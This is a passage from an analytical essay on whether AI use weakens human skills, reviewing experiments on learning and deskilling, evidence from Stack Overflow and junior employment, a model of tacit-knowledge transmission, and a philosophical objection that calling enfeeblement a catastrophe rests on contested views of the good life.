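Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for three randomised experiments. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had been given the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant and set everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

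The researchers acknowledge a flaw in this experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but participants in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still solve three by copying from the AI. In total, exclusions removed 6 people from the AI group and 43 from the control group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

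Their next experiment replaced the hurdle with a short test that everyone took unaided at the start. Among the 585 participants left in the analysis, the gap in correct answers shrank to 71 against 77 percent. The standardised effect (Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by how much individuals typically vary) fell from 0.45 to 0.20, which is usually considered small. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A final experiment on reading comprehension, with 168 people in the analysis, found a larger gap in correct answers (76 against 89 percent) and more skipping in the AI group (8 against 1 percent).

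In the second fraction experiment, test scores varied a lot with how people had used the AI. In the AI group, 61 percent said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group, which was never offered the AI. The few who ignored the AI solved 89 percent, far more than the control group. Being offered an AI and ignoring it presumably doesn't improve anyone's arithmetic, so these groups must have differed in some other way, such as how hard they were willing to try.

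The gap probably combines missed practice with a reluctance to do by hand what a machine had just been doing instantly, since people don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had spent that time practising, with corrections after each mistake, and one of the three test problems was a repeat of a practice problem. If the reluctance lasted, it would matter for enfeeblement, which includes a loss of will as well as skill. But the participants had little reason to persist, because they earned nothing for correct answers. They also took the test straight away, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

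### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most famous study in this area and one of the weakest. In it, 54 people wrote short essays while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. Each person attended three sessions under the same condition. Four months after the study began, 18 of them came back for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT.

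The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at recalling what they had written. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the former ChatGPT users still showed reduced engagement when they wrote unaided, and called the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

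*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), a friendly but damaging critique, estimates that a study of this design needs about 159 participants. The original researchers may have run as many as a thousand statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, and they don't explain clearly how they corrected for the resulting false positives. In the beta band, one of the frequency ranges of brain activity, connection counts suggest more engagement in the ChatGPT group than in the unaided one. The preprint also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used no tool, which counts against a theory that any delegation to a tool builds up cognitive debt.

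Even if the analysis were flawless, the study would provide little evidence about premise 1. People find it hard to quote sentences a chatbot wrote for them, but that doesn't mean they have become worse at writing. Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity could reflect attention, strategy or motivation. To find out whether skill had declined, the researchers would have had to test each person's unaided writing before and after months of using ChatGPT, and compare any change with that in people who never used it. The fourth session loosely resembles such a test, but it had only about nine people in each group.

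### Pupils who get the answers

The best experiment on learning comes from a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes totalling nearly a thousand pupils to practise mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with only their books and notes. In each of four ninety-minute sessions over one term, a teacher reviewed the topic, the pupils practised, and then everyone sat an exam without aids.

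Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the control group on practice problems and 17 percent worse on the exam. The chatbot was wrong about half the time on these practice problems, and many pupils seem to have used it just to get answers. The pupils with the chatbot didn't think they had learned any less.

The researchers set up the other version as a tutor. They gave it the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told it to give hints and withhold the answer. Pupils who used it did 127 percent better than the control group in practice, and about the same in the exam. So the tutor removed most or all of the harm, and a skeptic can reasonably say that the problem lies in one badly designed product. However, a school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have badly overestimated how much it helped pupils learn.

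The exam came at the end of each session, so we can't entirely exclude a withdrawal effect. But the pupils were tested on material they had just practised, and the most natural explanation is that they hadn't learned it. In *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), André Barcaui assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent of the questions right and the others 68.5 percent ($d = 0.68$). This was a single test on one topic, but impatience at losing a chatbot can't explain a gap that appears six weeks later.

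Trials like these don't show what students do when no researcher is involved. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require handling a graph on the screen. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell steadily relative to graph problems, by 27 percent over eleven quarters. It fell by 31 percent among high-school students and 9 percent among middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. The time spent on word problems also fell in unsupervised college placement tests, but not in supervised ones.

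That is persuasive evidence that many students were getting answers from AI, but the evidence that they learned less is weaker. The odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, based on 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. (If 70 percent of students would otherwise have answered correctly, about 64 percent would now.) The true fall could plausibly be from 2 to 44 percent. The researchers also could not see who had used AI. The test results and the study times come from different sets of records, so the students who rushed their homework may not be the ones who got the questions wrong.

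Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no rival explanation fits, because on unsupervised tests the odds of a correct answer went up by 85 percent. But the drop on supervised tests and the rise on unsupervised ones could have different causes. For example, students could have become worse at reading, which would lower their scores on supervised word problems, while cheating could have raised their unsupervised scores. Most of the authors work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, though it is hard to see what the company would gain from this finding.

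A skeptic can also cite trials in which AI improved learning. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson through an AI tutor at home and another in a well-run class, swapping the formats for half the students. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. In Nigeria, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone (2025) ran a six-week after-school programme in which pupils used a chatbot with guidance from teachers. The pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than a control group on a written test.

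These results have weaknesses. Kestin's students took their tests immediately, and the tutor was carefully built for the course. The Nigerian control group got no after-school programme at all, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from six weeks of extra teaching. Ruiqi Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled 69 experimental studies and found that ChatGPT improved students' performance on average. But they warned that the final assessments in many studies were questionable, and if students can still use ChatGPT during the test, a good score doesn't show what they have learned.

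Still, the tutoring trials refute any claim that AI help as such prevents learning. They fit Bastani's results, in which the same underlying model harmed learning only when it gave students the answer.

### Programmers learning on the job

Proponents of the enfeeblement argument worry about working adults as well as pupils. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz ($d = 0.74$). The paper reports this as a 17 percent difference, though 4.15 is about 15 percent of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the control group had made more errors during the tasks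 and had to fix them. On average, the AI group was not significantly faster.

With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The study ran in a single sitting, so it shows that people learned less about Trio in half an hour and can't show that anyone became a worse programmer. The participants also had less reason to learn the library than employees who would soon need it at work, although Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, says they knew a quiz was coming. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that write whole programs with little human involvement to do more harm than the chat assistant they tested.

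Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they worked. Two people who generated code and then questioned the AI until they understood it averaged 86 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent, and four who delegated everything averaged 39 percent. Four who kept asking the AI to debug their code did worst, averaging 24 percent, and were also the slowest. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to work, so the results don't prove that the low scorers would have done better by working differently.

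Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, accepts the main result but doubts that it matters much. He points out in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that many of the AI users retyped the AI's code by hand, which took time and did nothing for their quiz scores. The other AI users were 25 percent faster. He adds that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. If a programmer learns 75 percent as much from each task, to use his hypothetical figure, she needs to finish a third more tasks to break even, which she can do in the same total time if each task takes a quarter less time.

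This is a fair point about how to measure learning, but it assumes that skimming four tasks teaches as much as working through three. That may be true for recalling function names, but it seems doubtful for finding errors, where Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap. A person can skim any number of tasks without having to find out why something broke. Goedecke himself doubts the assumption, and suspects that nothing really replaces working painstakingly through code by hand.

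Data from a longer period suggest that some people use AI without giving up practice. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them qualified for supervised contests that forbid AI. The pattern suggests that people who use AI alongside practice qualify, while those who use it in place of practice do not. The study is observational, and people who love practising may differ in many other ways. Still, people who want to win a contest without AI have a reason to stay good, as the professional Go players did.

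### Experts and deskilling

Everyone in these trials was learning something new, practising briefly or writing an essay. For most adults who use AI at work, the question is whether they will lose a skill they already have, and there is much less evidence about that.

Two surveys from 2025 often appear in this debate. Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), cognitive offloading statistically accounted for this link, which was strongest among younger people. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 office workers, who reported thinking less critically about a task the more they trusted the AI to do it. Neither survey can show that AI caused the difference. People who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more, and someone who reports checking an email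 less carefully hasn't necessarily become less able to check it.

The study that comes closest to showing deskilling is about colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the share was 22.4 percent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower in the later period.

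The doctors were still using AI during the period in which their unaided performance fell, although retellings often suggest that they got worse after it was taken away. Their centres were in a trial that randomly assigned AI use by date, so a doctor might have it one day and not the next. But the comparison Budzyń and colleagues made was not randomised, because it set all the unaided examinations after AI arrived against the examinations before. There was no comparison group of centres that never got the AI. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies in total against 795, so tired or hurried doctors may account for some of the decline.

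If the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have lost some of their ability to see adenomas, or they may have got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen and looked less carefully without it. Adenomas go unnoticed either way, but a bad habit would presumably fade if the AI were removed for good, while a lost ability might take retraining to recover. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to follow the doctors through some months without AI. The result is worrying because it concerns experts doing real work, but it can't establish a lasting loss of skill.

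In customer support, by contrast, workers apparently learned from using AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company as it gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average, with much larger gains among the less experienced. Even when the AI went down, they handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced, whereas dependence on it should have made them slower. The improvement during outages was greater for agents who had used the AI longer and followed its advice more closely.

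Outages are a good test because the agents didn't choose when to work without the AI. But there were few outages, and the time taken to finish a chat is only a rough measure of skill. The AI had also learned from the company's own conversations, including those of its best agents, so it was showing novices how good agents talk to customers. The agents still read every suggestion and decided what to send, so they kept practising. A system that answered customers directly would have left them nothing to practise on. The companies in the proponents' scenario would want that system because it is cheaper.

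### How far the first premise stands

The table sets the studies side by side by when people worked without AI and what a difference in performance could mean.

| Study | When people worked without AI | Result | What a difference could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Within minutes | Smaller gain in speed, same accuracy | Withdrawal effect or less learning |
| Liu and colleagues | At once | 6 to 17 points fewer problems solved | Withdrawal effect or missed practice |
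| Kosmyna and colleagues | Fourth session, months after the first | Poor recall, disputed brain measures | Little, without a test of writing skill |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same session | 17 percent lower with a chatbot, about equal with a tutor | Failure to learn, perhaps some withdrawal |
| Barcaui | 45 days later | 11 points lower | Failure to learn |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Later supervised tests | 25 percent lower odds | Failure to learn, if AI is the cause |
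| Shen and Tamkin | Same sitting | About 15 points lower | Failure to learn |
| Budzyń and colleagues | While still using AI on other days | 6 points fewer patients with an adenoma found | Deskilling, habit or workload |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | During outages | Faster than before AI | Learning from the AI |

Premise 1 makes two claims joined by "or", and one has much better evidence than the other. There is now decent evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill. Bastani, Barcaui, and Shen and Tamkin worked with different people and subjects, but all three studies assigned the AI at random and found that people with unrestricted access learned less. The effects are mostly small to moderate. The claim that AI erodes skills people already have depends on one before-and-after study without a comparison group, and the study of support agents, which is at least as good, points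 in the opposite direction.

The evidence supports the claim that people learn less when AI does the work they would have learned from, but it doesn't show that AI prevents learning no matter how people use it. Goedecke calls it obvious that people learn less when AI does the work for them, and he has a point, although the Turkish pupils didn't notice that they were learning less.

Proponents can reply that if people prefer to be given answers, it doesn't matter whether a well-designed tutor would be harmless. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, most of those with access to AI mainly asked for answers, and the ALEKS records suggest that many students do the same when unsupervised. I think this is the proponents' strongest point, though the participants had nothing to gain from learning fractions. People who need a skill, such as contest programmers, may behave differently. So a lot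 depends on whether the skill will still be worth having, which is Russell's argument about incentives again, and an hour-long trial can't settle that.

The short trials might also understate the problem, because a small loss of practice repeated every day for ten years could have a much worse effect than anything researchers have measured. The effect could also level off, or people could notice and compensate. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* explains why nobody knows. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale, while company records of AI use cover many people but don't show what any of them can do unaided. A trial that followed a few hundred trainee radiologists or engineers for two or three years, and regularly tested them without AI, would be more useful than another dozen hour-long studies.

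A skeptic therefore has good grounds to reject confident claims that AI is already making skilled people less skilled, but not to reject premise 1, because a failure to learn is enough to satisfy it. Granting the premise helps the proponent only modestly, since on the earlier illustrative figures, raising its probability from 70 to 100 percent raises the probability of the conclusion from about 24 to 34 percent.

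## The missing step from individual skill to a society's competence

Even if AI keeps a great many people from learning, the second premise, that the loss reaches capacities a society needs to run itself, could still be false. A country needs enough people who can keep its water clean and its courts open, and it can have them even if nearly everyone else has forgotten how. Proponents say little about how individuals' loss of skills would add up to a society's loss of these capacities.

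### How a society keeps a skill that most people lose

The share of American workers in agriculture fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 1.9 percent in 2000, according to figures that Dimitri, Effland and Conklin compiled for the US Department of Agriculture in 2005. The population grew from 76 million to 281 million over the same century, and the loss of farmers caused no hunger. The department estimates that farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2021. Testing whether random adults could milk a cow in 1900 and again in 2000 would have correctly shown a collapse in individual farming skill, even though the country had become much better at feeding itself.

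People who stayed in farming got more practice than ever, on more land and with better machines. Some of those who left became the vets, plant breeders and mechanics farmers now rely on. Kallel and El Louadi expect that something similar could happen with AI. They warn against assuming that effort vanishes when a machine takes over a task, because people may turn to harder problems and share what they find. They write that if researchers showed this happens systematically, the theory that AI drains a shared stock of knowledge would fail outright.

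A little arithmetic shows how far apart individual and social skill can be. Suppose a country has $n$ adults, a share $p$ of them can do some task without AI, and the country needs $K$ such people. It has enough as long as

$$pn \geq K.$$

If a country has 100 million adults and needs 50,000 who can do the task, $p$ could fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent and the country would still have twice as many as it needed. Experiments on fractions and essays therefore provide little evidence about the second premise, because they estimate effects on typical pupils and volunteers, and the country may not depend on typical people for the task.

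But a society's competence depends heavily on who loses the skill. Tractors took practice away from people who were leaving farming anyway, while software that reads scans takes it away from the radiologists everyone else relies on. Despite its weaknesses, the Polish colonoscopy study is more relevant here than any of the classroom trials because its subjects were specialists. A skeptic can use farming to dismiss worries about the public's mental arithmetic, but needs a different argument about specialists who stop practising.

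The country also has to replace its $K$ people in every generation. American farming is less reassuring on this point, since the average age of producers in the 2022 farm census was 58, and fewer than one in ten were under 35. So a society can have plenty of experts today and still be on course to run short later.

### Programmers stop asking in public

The first candidate for society-wide evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Anyone can read the answers, so the site is an unusually full record of a profession solving its problems together.

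del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared activity on the site with activity on similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. An earlier version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), used the Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts of Stack Overflow and two mathematics forums as the comparison. The estimate there was $-0.17$ on a logarithmic scale, which means that weekly posts fell by $1 - e^{-0.17}$, or 15.6 percent, relative to the other sites. Readers went on voting for posts much as before, so the quality of what remained had apparently not changed. By Kallel and El Louadi's account, the 2024 study put the fall in questions at roughly a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release.

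The fall has since become far steeper. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined about 2.3 million Stack Overflow questions on 30 programming languages. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions was about 80 percent below the earlier trend. The exact figure is uncertain because the researchers projected three years ahead from only two years of data. They also had no comparison sites for this estimate, so it includes the effects of everything else that happened to Stack Overflow, such as a strike by its volunteer moderators in 2023. Still, AI seems to explain a large part of the decline, because questions fell fastest in the most popular languages, where chatbots had the most material to learn from.

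Easy questions have almost disappeared. Han and colleagues used a language model to sort a sample of 54,600 questions about Python, the most common language on the site, by difficulty. Basic questions made up about 33 percent before ChatGPT and about 7 percent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. Programmers probably still discuss fewer hard problems in public than they used to, because these are shares of a much smaller total. If Python questions also fell by 80 percent, basic questions fell by about 96 percent and advanced ones by about 28 percent.

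The sorting is also less certain than it looks. Four people classified 324 questions by hand, but they all agreed on only 124, and the researchers checked the language model against just those clearest cases. The researchers also measured complexity by counting the branches and loops in the questions' code, and found that questions in 13 languages had become only about 5 percent more complex than the earlier trend predicted.

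The main difficulty for proponents is that questions on Stack Overflow don't measure skill. People ask when they don't know something, and a programmer who gets the fix from a chatbot may learn as much as she would have from a stranger's answer. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the reasoning may have moved to private chats and companies' internal wikis, where researchers can't count it. If so, programmers still reason as much as before. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* reported that activity in Reddit's communities of programmers did not fall in the same way. That is evidence against the idea that programmers have stopped talking to each other, although it can't show how well they would work alone.

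Even if the reasoning has only moved into private chats, the next person with the same problem can't read it. How much this matters depends on whether that person also has a good chatbot, and on whether chatbots will stay good when people publish fewer answers for them to learn from. Stack Overflow still held about 60 million questions and answers in January 2026. These will become less useful as programming languages change, but people who have stopped adding to them have not yet lost the ability to use them.

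The Stack Overflow evidence shows that a whole profession can change how it shares knowledge within three years, without anyone deciding that it should. This makes a rapid social loss more plausible, but it is weak evidence that programmers as a group can do less than they could in 2022.

### Fewer junior jobs

The second candidate is the supply of junior jobs, where people become experts. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked these jobs using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They found no evidence of widespread job losses up to June 2026. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

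An occupation is exposed to AI if AI could do much of its work, or if people already use AI for it. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, explains that researchers combine measures of exposure with employment records and look for patterns. It describes this work as still at an early stage. Such patterns can have causes other than AI. Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected to the payroll study as soon as its first version came out in August 2025.

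One rival explanation is the state of the economy in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March of that year, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic soon cut back. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing makes the effects harder to attribute to chatbots, because ChatGPT was not released until November 30 of that year.

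Remote work is another possible explanation. AI is best at work done on a screen, which is also the easiest to do from home, and novices are harder to train from a distance. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues, who found that younger engineers at a large American firm received more feedback and later wrote better code if they sat near experienced colleagues. If employers noticed that juniors were learning slowly at home, they might have hired fewer of them and kept their experienced staff. The payroll records would then look much as they do, even if AI had played no part.

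Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported in 2025 that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. The better reply to both rival explanations, interest rates and remote work, is that the gap has kept growing since the 2025 version of the study, when it was about 16 percent. Interest rates began to fall in September 2024, and remote work had levelled off by then, so neither easily explains why young workers fell further behind in 2026, though employers may react slowly to such changes.

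Other studies have mixed results. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that American firms that adopted generative AI cut junior but not senior employment, by 9 percent relative to firms that didn't adopt it. He also cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that Danish workers had widely adopted chatbots with little measurable effect on their earnings. It seems more likely than not that AI has reduced the number of junior jobs in some occupations, at least in the United States. But nobody has shown that the people who missed out on those jobs will never learn the work, and some may start at 27 instead of 23.

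### From fewer juniors to weaker experts

If the loss is permanent, careers last forty years, and every new cohort is 19 percent smaller than cohorts used to be, a profession shrinks by about 5 percent in the first ten years and by 19 percent after forty. A fall in numbers alone is a poor argument for catastrophe, because most countries could cope with a decline of that size, particularly if AI makes each remaining expert more productive.

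Ide's argument is about who teaches novices. Much expertise is tacit, meaning that people pass it on by practice and example and that written instructions don't fully capture it. In the 2026 revision of his model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each expert runs a project of $N$ routine tasks. Machines do $I$ of them and novices do the rest, so the expert takes on $N - I$ novices, each of whom learns exactly what that expert knows.

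The best experts pass their skill to several people each, while the weakest attract no novices at all, so every generation is more skilled than the last. Ide shows that output eventually grows each period by a factor of

$$(N - I)^{\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is larger when outstanding experts are more common.

If machines take over a further $\Delta$ tasks, output rises at first, because in the model machines do these tasks better than novices. But the top experts take on fewer novices, and the remaining novices have to learn from weaker experts. Those novices then become weaker teachers themselves, and the growth factor drops permanently to $(N - I - \Delta)^{\theta}$. In the example that Ide plots, machines are twice as productive as novices, with $N = 2.7$, $I = 1$, $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.5$. Growth falls from about 30 percent a period to about 10 percent. Output initially rises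 by about two thirds, but by the third period, or after roughly thirty years, it is lower than it would have been without the extra automation. Ide chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as estimates.

Every novice in this example still has a job, so a government could see steady junior employment and miss the problem. Some evidence from outside AI suggests that the quality of a first job matters in this way. Ide cites a study by Oyer, which found that economists who graduated in a bad year started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards.

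The experts in the model have little reason to refuse to automate. A novice can't borrow against a skill she hasn't learned yet, since no bank could repossess it, so she pays for her training by doing dull work for low wages. Once a machine does that work better, she has nothing to offer in exchange for training. The expert gains from the machine now and bears none of the loss to the people the novice would later have taught.

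In the original 2025 version, Ide roughly estimated how much this might matter, assuming that the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year and that about two thirds of this growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. Automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks would then lower annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent would lower it by about 0.35. In the worse case, output after a century would be 16 to 20 percent below what it would have been. That is a large loss, but an economy growing by 2 percent a year becomes about seven times as large in a century, so the society in his example would still end up about six times as rich as it began, which is hard to describe as enfeeblement.

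The 2025 version also includes an outcome Ide calls "Learning Breakdown", in which automation goes so far that novices rarely meet experts, tacit knowledge erodes and the economy stagnates. This is closer to what proponents fear, though a stagnant economy is still less severe than a society that can't run itself.

In the model, skill can also spread faster than before if machines save experts enough time to run more projects at once, because the best experts may then end up with more novices in total. New kinds of junior work would have the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but he acknowledges it doesn't yet show where the displaced juniors end up.

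In his model, no project can run without a human expert. He uses it to explain how AI could weaken the next generation of experts while people still depend on them. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with a world in which machines have taken over the experts' work as well. Apprenticeships would no longer exist in that world, so results about them would not apply.

### What it means that few have looked

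Proponents can reply that few researchers have looked for a social loss. Chalkidis and Søgaard's count of 10 papers among about 18,000 supports this reply, but their method was rough. They searched NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences, the main venues for research on machine learning and language processing. Their basic list of keywords for deskilling contained only "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation".

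This search misses papers that use other words. For example, none of the three terms would catch "skill formation", the phrase in the title of Shen and Tamkin's study. Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the safety documents of seven AI developers, and read each matching passage to check what it meant. They could not do this for thousands of conference papers, so they used narrower search terms, and they say they wanted the general trend, not exact numbers. The true count is probably higher than 10, but even 1,000 would be under 6 percent of the papers.

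AI companies may neglect enfeeblement for several reasons. They work first on harms the law requires them to prevent. A violent image is easy to recognise, whereas a slow loss of skill doesn't show up in any single answer from a chatbot. Companies also gain when people rely on their products. These reasons would apply whether the harm was enormous or trivial, so we can't infer danger from the neglect.

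Probability theory makes the same point. When researchers report no sign of a social loss, the odds that there is one should change by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{no findings} \mid \text{loss})}{P(\text{no findings} \mid \text{no loss})}.$$

Suppose researchers never raise false alarms. If their search would detect a real loss 80 percent of the time, finding nothing would cut the odds of a loss to a fifth of what they were. If it would detect one only 2 percent of the time, finding nothing would barely change the odds. Current research is much closer to the second case, so the lack of findings is very weak evidence either way.

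### What to measure

The most useful measurement would be a regular test of working specialists without AI. Pilots already take a similar test, since they have to pass regular simulator checks. In 2013 the American aviation regulator advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant autopilot use was eroding their skills. A country could test a random sample of its radiologists, grid operators and water engineers every year, after giving them a few days to readjust to working without AI so that a withdrawal effect doesn't distort the scores. School tests such as PISA can't replace this, since they cover fifteen-year-olds.

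If scores fell in many occupations and countries at once, with the steepest falls where people used AI most, that would be strong evidence for the second premise. A fall in one occupation in one country would be weak evidence, because the country could hire skilled workers from abroad. If scores held steady for ten years while AI took over more of the work, proponents would have to give up the premise or explain why the damage was still to come.

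Organisations could also practise running without AI. If a hospital switched off its diagnostic software for a day each year and recorded how many patients it could still treat, it would learn whether it has enough capable staff, which it can't tell from individual test scores. Hospitals would have to plan such drills carefully, and some would no doubt refuse.

Researchers could study the junior jobs by following the same people for longer. Payroll records might show whether someone who couldn't find a programming job at 23 has one at 30, and who trained her. If most people catch up, the worry about the supply of experts largely disappears. Stack Overflow is harder to study, because researchers would need access to private chats and company wikis to find out whether programmers now share their reasoning elsewhere or have stopped sharing it. They would also have to check whether solutions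 found there reach anyone else.

Even with all of this, we would still need to know how many capable people a society would need if the AI failed (the number $K$ in the inequality above) before we could say that it had lost a capacity it needs. Nobody has worked this out for most occupations, so a steep fall in test scores could be anything from a nuisance to an emergency.

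## The objection that enfeeblement is a moral judgement about how people should live

Suppose tests showed that a country could no longer run its water supply without AI. Its people might not mind, because the AI runs it well and everyone has more time for their friends and gardens. If proponents of the enfeeblement claim call this a catastrophe, a skeptic can ask what entitles them to tell contented people that their lives have gone wrong.

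A skeptic who asks this is disputing premise 4, that the result would be as bad as the other catastrophes on the list. The full argument runs roughly like this:

1. People in an enfeebled society could be safe, healthy and content.
2. If they are, the only thing wrong with their lives is that they do very little for themselves.
3. Doing little for oneself is a disaster only if effort and self-reliance are good for people whether or not they want them.
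4. Reasonable people disagree about that, so it should not decide what counts as a catastrophic risk.

Skeptics have to assemble this argument from writing mostly about law, welfare or paid work rather than enfeeblement.

Skeptics object that enfeeblement looks terrible only to people with a particular idea of how to live. The objection needs this claim, because calling anything a catastrophe is a value judgement. Nearly everyone can agree that the Black Death was a catastrophe because, whatever else they want from life, they don't want to die of plague.

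### Perfectionism, neutrality and paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that perfectionists think good things are good for some reason other than that people desire or enjoy them. Some appeal to human nature and hold, for example, that reasoning well is good because reasoning is essential to being human. Others simply list goods, such as friendship and knowledge. Kant thought people had a duty to develop their talents and not to devote their lives entirely to idleness and pleasure, even if they would like to.

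Some writers on AI make this kind of judgement openly. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025), an essay on ChatGPT, appeals to a "duty to develop our faculties" and raises the concern that machines will do this for us. *Against Moral Deference* (2026) discusses what worries would remain if AI were technically perfect. One, taken from Eisikovits and Feldman, is that people would lose practical wisdom, and the paper uses Aristotle's argument about the distinctive function of human beings to explain why that would be bad.

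Liberal neutrality is the view that the state should stay out of questions about how people should live. On one common version, a government should not justify its policies by appealing to ideas of the good life that reasonable people dispute. A government that taxed people to keep them self-reliant, on the grounds that self-reliance is noble, would break this rule. The rule applies only to states, so an author can list enfeeblement as a danger without breaking it, but the rule becomes relevant when officials use the list to decide what to fund or forbid.

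Perfectionists reject the neutrality rule. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that strict neutrality would threaten the survival of many cherished parts of our culture, and *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* defends a mild perfectionism as compatible with liberal ideas of legitimate government. So step 4 of the objection relies on a view about as contested as the one it would exclude.

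Paternalism is a separate matter from moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because one believes it will do them good. A warning about enfeeblement doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy, so it isn't paternalistic. Russell, as Rousse reports, wants a culture that prizes "autonomy, agency, and ability", and he can recommend one without forcing anybody to do anything.

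The charge of paternalism fits better when designers build the remedy into the product. If the woman who writes her French letters with a translation program has told it that she wants to learn French, hints serve her own aim. But if she just wants to send the letter, a program that insists on hints treats her like a child. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), an analysis of how AI assistance can go wrong, would call this unjustified paternalism, because it overrides an informed choice based on her considered values. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about AI that supports human flourishing, leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing, and mentions individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates.

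### Critics of the work ethic, and Danaher's utopia

Defenders of a future without work come closest to making this objection. In *Beyond the work-centred society*, Lewis (2018) responds to a British politician's claim that losing work takes away "the meaning and purpose of life", calling it an uncritical and narrow view of work as a moral good. Lewis is supporting Cholbi (2018), who suggests in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* that people may want to work because their options have been limited.

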